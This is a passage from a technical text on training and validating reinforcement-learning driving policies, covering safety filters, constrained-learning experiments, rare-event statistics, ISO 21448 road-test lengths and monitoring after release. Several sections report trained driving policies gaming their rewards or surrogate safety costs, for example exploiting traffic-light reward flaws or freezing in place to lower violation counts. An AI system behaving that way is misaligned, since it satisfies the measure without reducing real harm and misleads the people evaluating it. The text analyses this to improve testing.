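Another family of methods corrects the policy's actions one at a time. Bouton and colleagues' method of 2019, which lets the policy choose only among actions that keep the probability of a safe outcome above a threshold, is an early example in driving. A more recent tool is the *control barrier function*. It assigns each state a number $h$ that is positive while the car is safe and zero at the boundary, such as the squared distance to another vehicle minus the square of a safe distance. The filter requires that

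$$h_{t+1}\ge(1-\alpha)\,h_t,$$

and when the policy's action would break this rule, it substitutes the closest action that complies.

Suppose the safe distance is 10 metres, $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the car acts ten times per second. At 20 metres from another vehicle, $h$ is 300 and may fall to 270 in the next step, so the car can close the gap at up to 7.6 metres per second. At 12 metres, the permitted closing speed is about 1.8 metres per second. If the rule holds at every step, the car never reaches the 10-metre boundary.

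The filter's guarantee depends on a model of the traffic. Li and colleagues model other vehicles as keeping their speed and direction, with a learned correction for the model's errors. They also relax the filter for the roughly 95% of decisions where the policy's confidence in its prediction is fairly high, and tighten it for the rest. They adjust it this way because the car froze in 82% to 88% of test episodes with a fixed filter.

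A filter could even make things worse for the car that brakes at shadows. If the perception system reports the shadow as an object, the filter will make the car brake hard, even if the policy chose a sensible action.

A limit on every step can still imply a limit on the average. Half an hour at ten steps per second is 18,000 steps, so a policy meets the budget if its probability of starting a needless braking never exceeds $5\times10^{-4}/18{,}000\approx2.8\times10^{-8}$ at any step. This limit is much stricter than the criterion, and it requires an estimate accurate to about one in 36 million. It is hard to imagine a learned estimate being that accurate.

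An acceptance criterion thus requires a bound on the average, and ISO 21448's condition on known scenarios requires a bound for each important class of scenario. In principle, the multiplier method can provide both, with a separate multiplier for each class. Tail objectives and filters help a policy stay within these bounds but do not replace them.

### Four driving experiments

Recent experiments combine these methods. The table lists the constraint each experiment used and how often the trained policy crashed. Highway-Env is a simple traffic simulator, SUMO simulates traffic flow, and CARLA renders streets in three dimensions.

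| Study | Task and simulator | What the cost measures | Threshold | Test episodes with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* | Crossing an intersection without signals; Highway-Env | Predicted overlap with other vehicles | 0.05 | 1.6% |
| Hu and colleagues | Two signalled intersections, and a long mixed route; SUMO, with emergencies in CARLA | Predicted violations and uncertainty | 0.5 | 3% and 5% (SUMO) |
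| Jiang and colleagues | Swerving around a stationary obstacle on a slippery road; vehicle-dynamics simulation | Learned estimate of future danger | 1.0 | 0% over ten random seeds |
| Li and colleagues | Crossing an intersection without signals; Highway-Env | No cost limit; worst quarter of the reward, plus a filter | None | 4.5% to 8.8%, including rule violations |

Hu and colleagues' figures come from their results table. The text of their paper gives lower figures, 1% for the intersections and less than 1% for the long route.

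All three thresholds appear among training settings such as learning rates and discount factors, and their units make them hard to relate to a rate of harm. Hu and colleagues' risk score is 0.9 times the predicted probability of a violation plus 0.1 times the uncertainty of the prediction, which they scale from 0 to 1. With no uncertainty, a limit of 0.5 on the average score would permit an average predicted probability of up to 56%. Such a limit would hardly constrain a policy that crashes in a few per cent of episodes. Much of the policy's safety may come from other parts of the method, such as the large fixed loss it assigns to unsafe outcomes.

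Jiang and colleagues use a cost that is 0 while the car can still be kept safe and rises to 1 for a clear violation. They limit the discounted sum of this cost to 1.0 with $\gamma=0.99$, which would allow an average cost of 0.01 per step over a long drive. This limit is strict on their scale, but the scale does not measure collisions or injuries.

Li and colleagues set no limit for their own method but gave the constrained algorithms they compared it with a limit of 0.2, with a cost of 5 for a collision. Discounting reduces the cost of a collision ten seconds into an episode to about 1.8. A limit of 0.2 on the discounted sum from the start of an episode would allow such collisions in about 11% of episodes if nothing else had a cost. The ordinary multiplier method ended 12.4% of its episodes on mixed routes in a violation. This poor result may be due to the loose limit as much as to the algorithm,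 so it is weak evidence of how the algorithm would perform with a strict limit.

The intersection study reports large gains over established methods, with 1.6% compared with 12.6% for a multiplier method and 25.9% for constrained policy optimisation. Its algorithm starts with a multiplier, then corrects any action whose estimated future cost exceeds 0.05, making up to 50 small adjustments. If the estimated cost is still over the limit after that, the car takes the action anyway.

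But the new algorithm also had a better network than the two older methods for interpreting the positions of other cars. When the researchers tested the parts separately, the plain algorithm crashed in 15.2% of episodes. Adding only the safety correction lowered this to 7.6%, and adding only the better network lowered it to 4.3%. The better network therefore reduced crashes more than the safety constraint did, and the comparison with the older methods overstates the constraint's effect.

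Li and colleagues gave all the algorithms comparable networks. On mixed routes, 15.2% of episodes ended in a violation with a plain ensemble of value estimators, 10.1% with the tail objective, and 4.5% with the adaptive filter as well. In a denser left-turn test, the rates were 28.5%, 15.5% and 7.9%, respectively.

These rates are far from any acceptance criterion. An episode in the intersection study lasts at most 25 seconds, so a collision rate of 1.6% per episode is at least 2.3 collisions per hour of such driving. The running example allows $10^{-3}$ needless brakings per hour, and one in a hundred of these causes a collision, so it allows $10^{-5}$ collisions per hour. The researchers deliberately made the traffic difficult, so an ordinary drive would be safer, but it is very unlikely to be 200,000 times safer.

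In the reachability experiment, all three versions that Jiang and colleagues compared avoided the obstacle in every run. This is weak evidence of safety because each version had only ten runs, and a policy that crashed a quarter of the time would still have a 6% chance of completing ten without a collision. The versions differed only in how often the car then recovered and reached its target, which was 100% of runs for the full method, 90% with the ordinary Lagrange multiplier update and 70% with a cost based only on the present moment.

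Jiang and colleagues also tested their policy in a production car, with its stability control switched off, at about 54 km/h on a slippery track. The policy roughly halved the car's peak sideways speed compared with a conventional planner and controller, from 1.24 to 0.67 metres per second. The test shows that the policy can work outside the simulator, but it involved one stationary obstacle.

### Why a budget of 5×10⁻⁴ is hard to learn from

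With collisions in several per cent of episodes, an algorithm sees many examples of what it should avoid. A policy at the limit of the running example brakes needlessly once in 2,000 episodes. A batch of 1,000 episodes then contains 0.5 such events on average, and the probability that it contains none is

$$e^{-1000\times5\times10^{-4}}=e^{-0.5}\approx0.61.$$

The measured cost is therefore zero in 61% of batches, and the multiplier falls. This does not show that the policy meets the budget, because a policy at twice the permitted rate also produces an empty batch 37% of the time. No batch of this size can give a measured cost close to the true value, since even a single event makes it 0.001, twice the budget. That event raises the multiplier by as much as an empty batch lowers it.

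Constrained policy optimisation has a similar difficulty. If it calculates the cost gradient $b$ directly from a batch without events, $b$ is zero, and the algorithm takes the step that most increases the reward, as if there were no budget.

Larger batches help slowly. For rare, independent events, the relative standard error of an estimated rate is one divided by the square root of the number of events. An error of 10% requires 100 events, and so

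$$N=\frac{100}{5\times10^{-4}}=200{,}000\text{ episodes},$$

or 100,000 hours of simulated driving to measure a single policy. Training may involve thousands of policies, since every update produces a new one. Averaging the cost over many successive batches, as Jiang and colleagues do with a running average, reduces the noise but mixes the current policy's cost with that of its predecessors.

The problem also grows as training succeeds, because there is less to learn from when fewer violations remain. Hu and colleagues give this as the main reason constrained methods often fail to eliminate violations altogether. Li and colleagues describe the same weakness near the constraint boundary.

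### Getting more information from each episode

One response is to make the dangerous situation more common, as with the bridge in low sun that appears in every second episode instead of one in a hundred, and to weight each episode's cost by the ratio of its frequency on the road to its frequency in training:

$$J_c=\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\left[\frac{p_{\text{road}}}{p_{\text{train}}}\,C\right].$$

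Each needless braking event is then weighted by 0.02 if the episode has a bridge and by $0.99/0.5=1.98$ otherwise. A policy at the limit now brakes needlessly 0.025 times per episode, so collecting 100 events takes 4,000 episodes instead of 200,000. A batch of 1,000 episodes with no needless braking becomes practically impossible.

The reward needs the same weights. Otherwise the algorithm optimizes the policy for a world where half of all trips pass such a bridge, and the car may learn to drive slowly everywhere. Oversampling helps only with triggers the developer knows about. If the car also brakes for steam rising from a manhole, a trigger nobody included, those events remain as rare as before and each now counts almost double, which makes the estimate noisier.

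A surrogate cost, such as a count of false collision predictions, works without changing the mix of episodes. A third approach is to learn an estimate of future cost. A second network, called a cost critic, predicts the total cost $Q_c$ that will follow an action $a_t$ in a state $s_t$, and the algorithm trains it towards the target

$$c_t+\gamma\,Q_c(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}).$$

After the vehicle brakes needlessly at a bridge, the critic's prediction rises first for the moment of braking, then for the moment before it, and so on back through the drive. One event can thus provide information about many earlier actions. But the critic can learn only from events that appear in its data. At the budget of the running example, a critic that always predicts zero is right about 1,999 episodes out of 2,000, so training does little to change that prediction.

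Jiang and colleagues avoid this shortage by learning the estimate from deliberately dangerous driving. Five professional drivers performed more than 300 avoidance manoeuvres. Adding mirrored and shifted copies brought the data to about 4.4 million samples, with collisions in 35% of the trajectories. From these data a network learned to predict the worst violation still to come, and so whether a car that is safe now can stay safe. The region where it can no longer stay safe extends further ahead of the obstacle at 15 metres per second than at 10. The estimate is useful because it gives every moment of driving a value, even if no accident follows. It applies to scenes like those in the data, with a stationary obstacle on a straight road. Jiang and colleagues leave moving obstacles and unfamiliar manoeuvres to future work.

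### Satisfying the surrogate without reducing harm

Training favors any behavior that lowers the measured cost, including behavior the designer did not intend, such as staying just outside a near-miss threshold. When the cost is a learned estimate, such loopholes are harder to see because they occur wherever the network underestimates danger. A policy that earns more reward in those situations will tend to enter them.

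The cost function in the intersection study predicts the paths of the surrounding vehicles, adds up the predicted overlaps and divides by the number of vehicles. The same predicted collision therefore adds a fifth as much to the cost with ten vehicles as with two. A policy could in theory reduce its cost by entering the intersection when it is crowded, though nothing in the published results suggests that it did.

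Standing still is a simpler way to satisfy a safety measure. In the dense left-turn test, one of Li and colleagues' fixed filters completed only 8.5% of the turns, compared with 86.3% for the complete method. The filter had violations in fewer episodes, 3.4% compared with 7.9%, but it had about 0.4 episodes with violations per completed turn, while the complete method had 0.09. On a public road, a car stopped in an intersection is also a hazard to others, which the simulator's violation rate may not include.

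Designers can guard against errors in a learned cost estimate in some ways. The intersection study trains two cost critics and uses the higher prediction. Hu and colleagues add uncertainty to the predicted cost, so that situations unlike those in training count as risky even when the predicted cost is low. Li and colleagues measure how much five networks disagree and restrict the policy more when they do. These methods help when the networks make different errors, but networks trained on the same data can all make the same one.

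The more dependable check is to count needless brakings separately from the false collision predictions used as a surrogate in training. If false predictions fall by 80% during training while needless brakings stay the same, the policy has learned to lower the surrogate without reducing the real event, and each remaining false prediction is five times as likely to end in braking. The developer can see this only by counting needless brakings on episodes with an ordinary mix of roads and lighting. The developer can then train the policy on the surrogate and use the count of needless brakings to decide whether the result is acceptable.

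### Self-play at large scale

Another way to get enough rare events is to simulate far more driving. In *self-play*, copies of the policy drive all or most of the cars, so each scene provides experience from many drivers at once, and the surrounding traffic drives better as the policy improves. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) controls up to 64 vehicles per scenario this way. If all 64 counted as separate drives, 200,000 episodes would require about 3,100 scenes, although cars in the same scene are not independent.

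The best-known example is Gigaflow, the simulator behind *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner et al., 2025). *SPACeR* (2025), which develops a related method, treats it as evidence that large-scale self-play can produce robust driving policies. *TerraZero* (2026) calls it the most comprehensive demonstration for driving so far, but points out that it used only synthetic maps and gave all simulated vehicles the same dynamics. A policy trained without heavy trucks or worn brakes may be less robust on real roads than its simulation results suggest.

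Distance between incidents is the natural measure for such policies because it allows comparison with human drivers. *Building reliable sim driving agents* gives human figures of 800,000 km per police-reported crash in the United States and 24,800 km per crash in San Francisco. In February 2025, it described the leading learned drivers as far below these figures. The national figure is close to what counting crashes gives; counting every crashed vehicle would give about 490,000 km.

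Many later results are still collision rates per scenario. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports collisions in fewer than 1.5% of scenarios, whether the policy drives among copies of itself or among recorded human drivers. Assuming, for illustration, that each scenario covers 100 metres, a rate of 1.5% would mean one collision every 6.7 km. The test itself may cause some of the collisions with recorded cars, because those cars follow their original paths whatever the policy does.

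Self-play can teach useful responses to rare events. In one example from *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), a policy trained to imitate recorded driving hit a car that slowed to a stop ahead of it. The moments before such a stop are too rare in recordings for the policy to have learned the right reaction. The version with self-play slowed early and drove around the car. On a benchmark with more realistic images, self-play training scored 14.6 points higher than imitation.

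Scale does not prevent a policy from exploiting its reward, however. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies in a similar way on a detailed map of a real city. The policies fell short of Gigaflow on two standard benchmarks. The researchers traced the gap to policies exploiting flaws in the reward at traffic lights and having no incentive to stop at stop signs. More simulated driving with the same reward would not create that incentive, but adding a cost for running a stop sign would.

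Self-play can also underestimate the risk of needless braking. *SPACeR* warns that policies trained this way can diverge from human behaviour and fail to coordinate safely with people. If the van behind the car is a copy of the same policy, it may keep a long gap and react within a tenth of a second, so that only one needless braking in 10,000 ends in a collision, instead of one in 100 with a human driver. A cost based on simulated collisions would then be 100 times too low, and the policy could keep braking at shadows with little penalty. The developer therefore needs simulated drivers that follow as closely and react as slowly as people do. Adding a small amount of human data to self-play, as *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* does, is a step towards this, but a low overall collision rate does not show that the simulated drivers react realistically when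 the car in front brakes for no reason.

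## Testing whether the trained policy meets the target

Training can end with an estimated cost below $d$ even though the finished car brakes needlessly more often than the criterion allows. The estimate comes from simulated traffic, often from batches with few or no needless brakings, and the algorithm has adjusted the policy to lower it. Before release, the developer has to separately support the claim that the car's true rate in its operational design domain is below $R_{HB}=10^{-3}$ per hour. Annex C.3 of ISO 21448 gives an example of a statistical test for such claims.

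### Three thousand hours without needless braking

The test, as Betschinske and colleagues formulate it, starts from the assumption that the policy is worse than the limit $R$. The developer may reject this assumption only if the observed result would be improbable for such a policy. If needless brakings follow a Poisson distribution, a policy exactly at the limit has at most $k$ of them in $\tau$ hours with probability

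$$P(X\le k)=\sum_{i=0}^{k}\frac{e^{-R\tau}(R\tau)^i}{i!},$$

and a worse policy has a smaller chance. The developer makes $\tau$ long enough to bring this probability down to $\alpha$, which is one minus the confidence level. If the test allows no events, only the term $e^{-R\tau}$ remains, and the validation target is

$$\tau=-\frac{\ln\alpha}{R}=-\frac{\ln(1-\text{confidence})}{R}.$$

For 95% confidence, $-\ln 0.05$ is about 3.00, so the car must drive about 3,000 hours without braking needlessly. Ten cars driving eight hours a day would finish in 38 days. A direct test of $10^{-7}$ fatalities per hour would take 30 million hours, or about ten years with 1,000 cars on the same schedule. The shorter test relies on the conversion from deaths to needless brakings but cannot check it, because a car that passes has not braked needlessly during the test.

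ISO 21448 requires a safety factor of at least 1 but does not set a confidence level. Betschinske and colleagues report that the standard's example uses 67%, and that raising this to 99% multiplies the distance by 4.6. These figures do not quite agree, because a multiplier of 4.6 fits a starting level of about 63%, at which $\tau$ is $1/R$, while starting from 67% would give 4.2. At 63%, the developer would need only 1,000 hours, but a policy that brakes needlessly twice as often as permitted would pass about one time in seven.

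A confidence level of 95% means that a policy at or above the limit passes at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that a policy that passes is 95% certain to be good enough. If 100 teams each test a policy slightly above the limit, about five of the policies will pass, even though none is good enough.

The calculation also assumes that events are independent and that their expected number is proportional to the hours driven. The test routes must therefore have the same mix of roads, light and traffic as the operational design domain. In three thousand hours on one commuter route, the vehicle would mostly encounter the same few bridges.

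Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, analysed tests whose results may depend on each other. They found that a long run of good results eventually lowers an assessor's confidence in the system unless the assessor had a certain level of confidence before testing began. In some cases, a record with no failures supports the system less than a record with a few. This may be because a perfect record makes it more plausible that the test keeps repeating the same easy conditions. However, they found other cases in which assuming that the results are independent is the cautious choice.

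If the car brakes needlessly before the 3,000 hours are over, it has failed the test. Depending on how severe the event could have been, the developer must modify the system and then start a new test. The developer may not extend the old test, because that would give a bad policy a second chance to pass. Suppose the developer continues to 4,744 hours after one event, which is the correct length for a test that allows one event from the start. A policy exactly at the limit then passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Extending the test again to 6,296 hours after a second event raises this to 9.4%.

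### Why the training budget must be stricter than the criterion

A policy whose true cost equals the budget of $5\times10^{-4}$ per half-hour episode meets the criterion, but it fails the zero-event test 95% of the time. Even a policy at half the permitted rate passes with a probability of only $e^{-1.5}$, or 22%. For a 90% chance of passing, the true rate $r$ must satisfy

$$e^{-3r/R}\ge0.9,$$

which gives about $R/28$. The developer would therefore have to train the policy to about $1.8\times10^{-5}$ needless brakings per episode, or one in 57,000 episodes. Measuring such a rate in simulation to within 10% takes 28 times as many episodes as measuring the original budget, which was already hard to estimate during training.

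A test that allows a few events takes longer but is easier for a good policy to pass. The table shows the options for $R_{HB}=10^{-3}$ per hour and 95% confidence.

| Events allowed | Factor in place of 3.00 | Test hours | Chance of passing at half the limit | True rate for a 90% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3,000 | 22% | 1/28 of the limit |
| 1 | 4.74 | 4,740 | 31% | 1/9 |
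| 2 | 6.30 | 6,300 | 39% | 1/6 |
| 10 | 16.96 | 17,000 | 77% | 1/2.4 |

Allowing ten events makes the test almost six times as long, but the developer can then train to a budget of about $2\times10^{-4}$ per episode. The best choice depends on how much an hour of road testing costs compared with further training. The developer has to choose the number of allowed events before the test starts, because raising it afterwards has the same effect as extending the test.

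This margin allows only for chance variation. If the developer thinks the car may brake needlessly up to three times as often on the road as in simulation, the training budget has to be cut to a third of its value, or about $6\times10^{-6}$ per episode for the zero-event test.

### Ways to shorten the test

Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways to reduce road testing. For each, they asked whether the saving can be calculated, what could invalidate the result, what is still missing before a developer can use it, and whether the tester needs access to the system's internals. Two of the ten, the steps from harm to behaviour and from behaviour to trigger, already underlie the limits of $10^{-3}$ per hour and 5% per pass under a bridge in low sun.

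**Sequential tests** let the developer evaluate the results continuously. In the version due to the statistician Abraham Wald, the developer compares the limit $R_0$ with a better rate $R_1$. After $T$ hours and $k$ events, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio in favour of $R_1$ is

$$\ln\Lambda=(R_0-R_1)\,T-k\ln\frac{R_0}{R_1}.$$

The policy passes when $\Lambda$ reaches $(1-\beta)/\alpha$ and fails when $\Lambda$ falls to $\beta/(1-\alpha)$, where $\beta$ is the accepted chance of failing a policy whose rate is $R_1$. With $R_1$ at a quarter of the limit, $\alpha=5\%$ and $\beta=10\%$, the policy passes after about 3,850 hours without an event, 5,700 hours with one or 7,550 hours with two. It fails if two events occur within the first 700 hours. If the policy's true rate is a quarter of the limit, the test takes roughly 6,000 hours on average. A fixed-length test that gives this policy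 the same chance of passing would take about 9,150 hours and allow up to four events.

The saving therefore comes from not having to restart after an event, and the shortest possible test becomes longer than 3,000 hours. Betschinske and colleagues, whose version decides only when an event occurs, calculate that to beat the shortest fixed test at 99% confidence, the developer would have to accept a chance of about 92% or more of failing a good system. They also warn about the choice of $R_1$. A method that Almasri and colleagues proposed in 2024 uses an alternative that is worse than the acceptable rate, so it tests whether the system is barely acceptable or clearly worse. This shortens the drive but no longer limits the chance that a slightly unacceptable system passes.

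**Bayesian methods** start from a *prior*, a probability distribution for the developer's belief about the rate before the test, and update it with the results. With a flat prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, a test without events again takes 3,000 hours to reach a 95% probability that the rate is below the limit. The formula in ISO 21448 comes from a Bayesian paper by Littlewood and Wright. Jeffreys' prior, another common choice, needs only 1,920 hours, but it gives more weight to rates near zero, so part of the apparent evidence comes from the prior instead of the driving. Betschinske and colleagues conclude that switching to Bayesian statistics does not by itself justify a shorter test, and they recommend the flat prior until there is an accepted way to turn earlier knowledge into a prior.

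Conservative Bayesian inference is an attempt at such a way. The assessor commits to only one or two statements about the system, and the method then assumes the least favourable prior that agrees with them. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends it to road tests with a few failures and lets the assessor include other evidence, such as the verification of a safety subsystem. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure before the test that the car brakes needlessly at most $10^{-4}$ times per hour. In the worst case, the remaining 10% lies just above the limit. The odds that the car is good enough then start at 9 to 1, and they grow with each hour without an event:

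$$\frac{0.9}{0.1}\;e^{(10^{-3}-10^{-4})\,T}\ge\frac{0.95}{0.05}.$$

This takes 830 hours instead of 3,000. If the assessor is only 50% sure, it takes 3,270 hours, longer than the ordinary test. The method shows how much the prior belief contributes, but someone still has to justify the 90% figure.

**Extreme value analysis** uses near-events that the ordinary test does not count. The developer defines a score for how close the car came to braking needlessly, fits a statistical distribution to the highest scores and extrapolates to the event itself. For example, suppose the car brakes at a score of 1, and false objects push the score above 0.6 eight times in 1,000 hours, above 0.7 four times and above 0.8 twice. The frequency halves with each step of 0.1. If that pattern continues, the car would brake needlessly 0.5 times per 1,000 hours, which is half the limit.

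Åsljung and colleagues applied this approach to recordings of everyday driving. Their predicted collision rates agreed with traffic statistics and required far less driving than the fixed test, but depended heavily on the chosen measure of danger. The approach also requires near-events that lead up gradually to the real one. A policy that brakes a little harder for darker shadows would produce them, but a network that recognises a shadow correctly at every bridge except one might produce none. Betschinske and colleagues consider the approach very promising, partly because it also shows how the system behaves when nothing goes wrong.

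**Demanding routes** concentrate the driving on situations where the car is likely to err. Under the 5% limit per pass, the car needed 59 passes without an error. On ordinary roads, where it meets a bridge in low sun once every 50 hours, 59 passes take 2,950 hours, almost exactly the length of the zero-event test. A route with one such pass per hour would take 59 hours. The saving is real only if low sun under bridges is the sole cause of needless braking and the developer knows how often the car meets it in normal use. Betschinske and colleagues found no published method that calculates such a saving for road tests, and they warn that a route may correlate with errors without causing them. The developer can still safely leave out driving in which the system is certain to be inactive.

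**Virtual driving** replays old recordings to new software. The practice is common in the industry and can spare the developer a new road test after each software change during development. But if the new car has a different camera, or the same camera in a different position, the old recordings no longer show what the new camera would record. The supplier ZF announced in 2021 that it could convert recordings into the view of a new sensor, but Betschinske and colleagues found no published details of how the conversion works.

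**Scenario-based tests** replace hours on the road with a catalogue of situations, weighted by how often each one occurs. Their main weakness is that passing a given number of scenarios can't be firmly equated with driving a given number of hours. Researchers have proposed measures of how completely a catalogue covers real traffic, but Betschinske and colleagues found no threshold for sufficient coverage. Testers also have to assume that results change smoothly between tested values, which is not always true. For example, they assume that a car that behaves well with the sun at 10 and 15 degrees will also behave well at 12.

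None of the ten approaches fully replaces road testing. Even a complete set of scenario tests would probably depend on it, because developers use road data to check whether the scenarios cover real traffic. How much road testing should remain is unsettled. According to Betschinske and colleagues, a draft of ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification on the safety of automated driving, suggested about as much for Level 3 systems as for current Level 2 systems. They point out that the usual calculation would give a far larger, infeasible amount for higher levels of automation.

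### Calculating the risk from its parts

BMW's safety framework avoids testing the whole car as a single unit. Werling and colleagues measure the components separately and combine the results in a statistical model. Their published figures are simplified for illustration. For a component that fails $n_f$ times in $n$ trials, or in $T$ hours of continuous operation, they estimate

$$\hat p=\frac{n_f+1}{n+2}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\hat\lambda=\frac{n_f+1}{T}.$$

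These are the averages of Bayesian estimates with flat priors. The added 1 prevents a component with no observed failures from receiving a failure rate of zero.

In one example, three sensors have missed a pedestrian in 0, 1 and 2 of 1,000 encounters, respectively. Their estimated failure probabilities are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. The car brakes if at least two sensors detect the pedestrian, so if the sensors fail independently, its probability of failing to brake is about $1.1\times10^{-5}$. To reach the same estimate by testing only the complete car, the developer would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure, 100 times as many.

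Independence often does not hold, and much of the framework deals with that. Heavy rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and makes the road slippery, so late detection and long braking distances tend to occur together. Werling and colleagues represent such links in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which variables influence which others. A computer then draws random values for rain, speed, detection distance and so on, calculates whether the car would collide and how fast, and converts the impact into a probability of injury. The average over many draws is the estimated risk.

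They apply this to a car encountering a vehicle that partly blocks its lane. From 100,000 draws, they estimate the probability of an injury of the relevant severity at $5.6\times10^{-5}$ per encounter, and the car meets such a vehicle 0.02 times per hour. The resulting rate of $1.1\times10^{-6}$ injuries per hour is about ten times the total allowance. In their analysis of the variables, the car's own speed appears to contribute most to the risk. The designers therefore limited how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in neighbouring lanes. They could have shortened the reaction time instead by removing a filter that waits for repeated detections, but that filter keeps needless braking rare.

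An estimated failure rate can be below the limit even when the drive is too short to pass the Poisson test. Werling and colleagues report 2,000 hours without a lane-keeping failure and an estimated rate of $5\times10^{-4}$ per hour. If the limit were $10^{-3}$, the estimate would be half the limit, but the drive would be 1,000 hours too short for the zero-event test at 95% confidence. With a flat prior, the probability that the true rate is below this limit is 86%. The estimate is a reasonable input to a calculation of expected risk, but a developer who has promised 95% confidence cannot cite it as proof. The margin of error of the simulated risk, about 19% in the lane example, reflects only the limited number of draws, not errors in the model such as a missing arrow between rain and friction.

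The framework suits a car in which separate sensors feed a known set of rules. A policy that turns camera images directly into braking has no separate parts to measure. If the policy only decides how to respond to detected objects, the developer can still measure the sensors separately but has to include the policy in the simulation. Yu and colleagues assume that planning software adds almost no risk, which is hard to defend for a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

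### Retrained policies

The 3,000 hours are evidence only about the weights that were tested. If the developer retrains the policy to stop at a newly built type of junction, its response to bridge shadows may unintentionally change too. The conversion from deaths to needless brakings, which Putze and colleagues want validated for each system, may also need new evidence.

Repeating the full test after every update would be slow, so researchers have looked for ways to reuse some of the old evidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes work by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, who use conservative Bayesian inference to treat safe driving before a change as evidence of safety after it, assuming the change was an improvement. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) covers more kinds of change,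 including changes in the surroundings, such as a new season in the same city. It combines evidence from before the change with weighted evidence from after it, so that less new driving is needed.

The usefulness of the old record depends on how well the developer can support the assumption that retraining improved the policy. Suppose there is a 10% chance that retraining made the policy worse, and that in that case the old record is no evidence of the new rate. Then the old record alone cannot justify more than 90% confidence, even if it covers a million hours. The assumption is particularly doubtful after retraining by reinforcement learning, because the average cost can fall while the cost at one kind of bridge rises.

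If only the weights have changed, the developer can first replay recordings from the old test to the new policy. If, for example, the new policy never brakes needlessly in 3,000 recorded hours and otherwise makes nearly the same decisions as the old one, that is good evidence that retraining did not disturb its response to those roads. The developer still needs to run new tests, on a track or on the road, wherever the new policy would have steered or braked differently.

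### The best of many checkpoints

A training run usually produces many *checkpoints*, saved versions of the policy from different moments in training, and the developer picks the one with the best results. The score of the chosen checkpoint is then too optimistic, because luck helped it to win. Suppose 100 checkpoints all brake needlessly at exactly the permitted rate, and the developer drives each for 3,000 simulated hours with different random traffic. Each has a 5% chance of showing no events. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one checkpoint passes is

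$$1-0.95^{100}\approx99.4\%.$$

The developer would almost certainly find a policy that seems to have passed, although none of them is better than the others.

One remedy is to set $\alpha$ to 0.05% for each checkpoint, which keeps the overall chance of a wrong pass at 5% but requires 7,600 hours without an event per checkpoint instead of 3,000. Choosing a checkpoint by any convenient method and then testing only that one on new data usually takes less testing. Werling and colleagues demand the same separation between development and validation data, and they recommend restricting the development team's access to the validation data so that it cannot influence the design, even indirectly.

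Testing a learned policy on new data requires more than changing the simulation's random numbers. If the developer selected the checkpoint on simulated copies of 20 bridges, the final test should include other bridges. The same bias arises when a developer retrains after each failed test and repeats the test. Even if retraining never improves a policy at the limit, the policy has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. A safety case should therefore report the failed attempts along with the successful one. Once the developer has used a recording of a failure for retraining, that recording is training data and no longer counts as independent evidence.

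### Rates measured in simulation

A simulator can run 30 million hours of driving, but the resulting rate applies to simulated cars, cameras and drivers. Betschinske and colleagues report that current models of sensors, surroundings and vehicles are not accurate enough to replace road tests completely, and that small errors can have large effects on the result. The problem is worse for a policy trained in the same simulator, because training may have taught it to rely on a flaw in the simulation, such as simulated shadows having slightly softer edges than real objects. Its simulated rate will then be too low, even if the simulator predicted the behaviour of other policies well.

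The developer can check the simulator's predictions against real driving, but only for events that are frequent enough. Suppose the simulator gives a rate of 0.05 false collision predictions per hour. The developer then expects 50 in 1,000 hours on matching roads, so a count of 100 would show that the simulated rate is too low by about a factor of two. If the simulator also gives a rate of $10^{-4}$ needless braking events per hour, the developer expects 0.1 in the same drive. The car will probably not brake needlessly at all, whether that rate is right or five times too low.

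The developer can also compare individual situations. Werling and colleagues suggest reproducing some of the simulated cases with the actual vehicle. For the shadow, the developer could drive under real bridges at various hours, recreate each pass in the simulator and compare the policy's braking commands. Large differences at a few bridges would be a reason to distrust the simulated rate, even if the averages agreed.

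### Monitoring after release

The evidence at release rests on assumptions about traffic, weather and use that may prove wrong. The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 added Clause 13, on the operation phase. As Betschinske and colleagues summarise it, the manufacturer must define a process for monitoring vehicles in the field, including checking whether the residual risk estimated at release was accurate. The clause's table of contents lists topics for observation and a process for evaluating and resolving problems.

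Werling and colleagues argue that such monitoring matters even after careful tests, because the developers may have overlooked a dangerous scenario and real conditions may differ from those they assumed. The frequency of scenarios can also change over time, possibly because of the automated cars themselves. In one of their examples, a team works around the clock to analyse every time a car in the fleet brings itself to a safe stop. If such stops cluster on one stretch of road, predefined criteria determine when the manufacturer immediately shuts the function down there.

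A fleet gathers evidence much faster than test cars. The 50,000 cars in the invented town drive 20 million hours a year, or about 55,000 hours a day. At the permitted rate they would brake needlessly about 55 times a day, so a doubling would be obvious within a day or two. With a first release of only 500 cars, the manufacturer could repeat the 3,000-hour test in less than a week while exposing far fewer people to an undetected problem. However, the car cannot identify needless braking itself, so the manufacturer has to recognise it from recordings or indirect signs, such as a driver pressing the accelerator immediately after the car brakes. That sign is not available in a driverless car.

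Deaths are too rare to serve as an early warning. A fleet at the limit would cause two a year on average, and four or more in 14% of years by chance alone. The intermediate events are much more informative because they are more frequent. The conversion predicted that 20,000 needless brakings a year would lead to 2,000 close encounters with a following vehicle, 200 collisions (about 17 a month) and two deaths. If the manufacturer counts 50 collisions in the first month while the number of needless brakings is as expected, the policy still meets $R_{HB}$, but the estimates of exposure and control were too optimistic. The manufacturer then has to lower $R_{HB}$ to about a third of its value and retrain or restrict the policy, without waiting for deaths to confirm the error.
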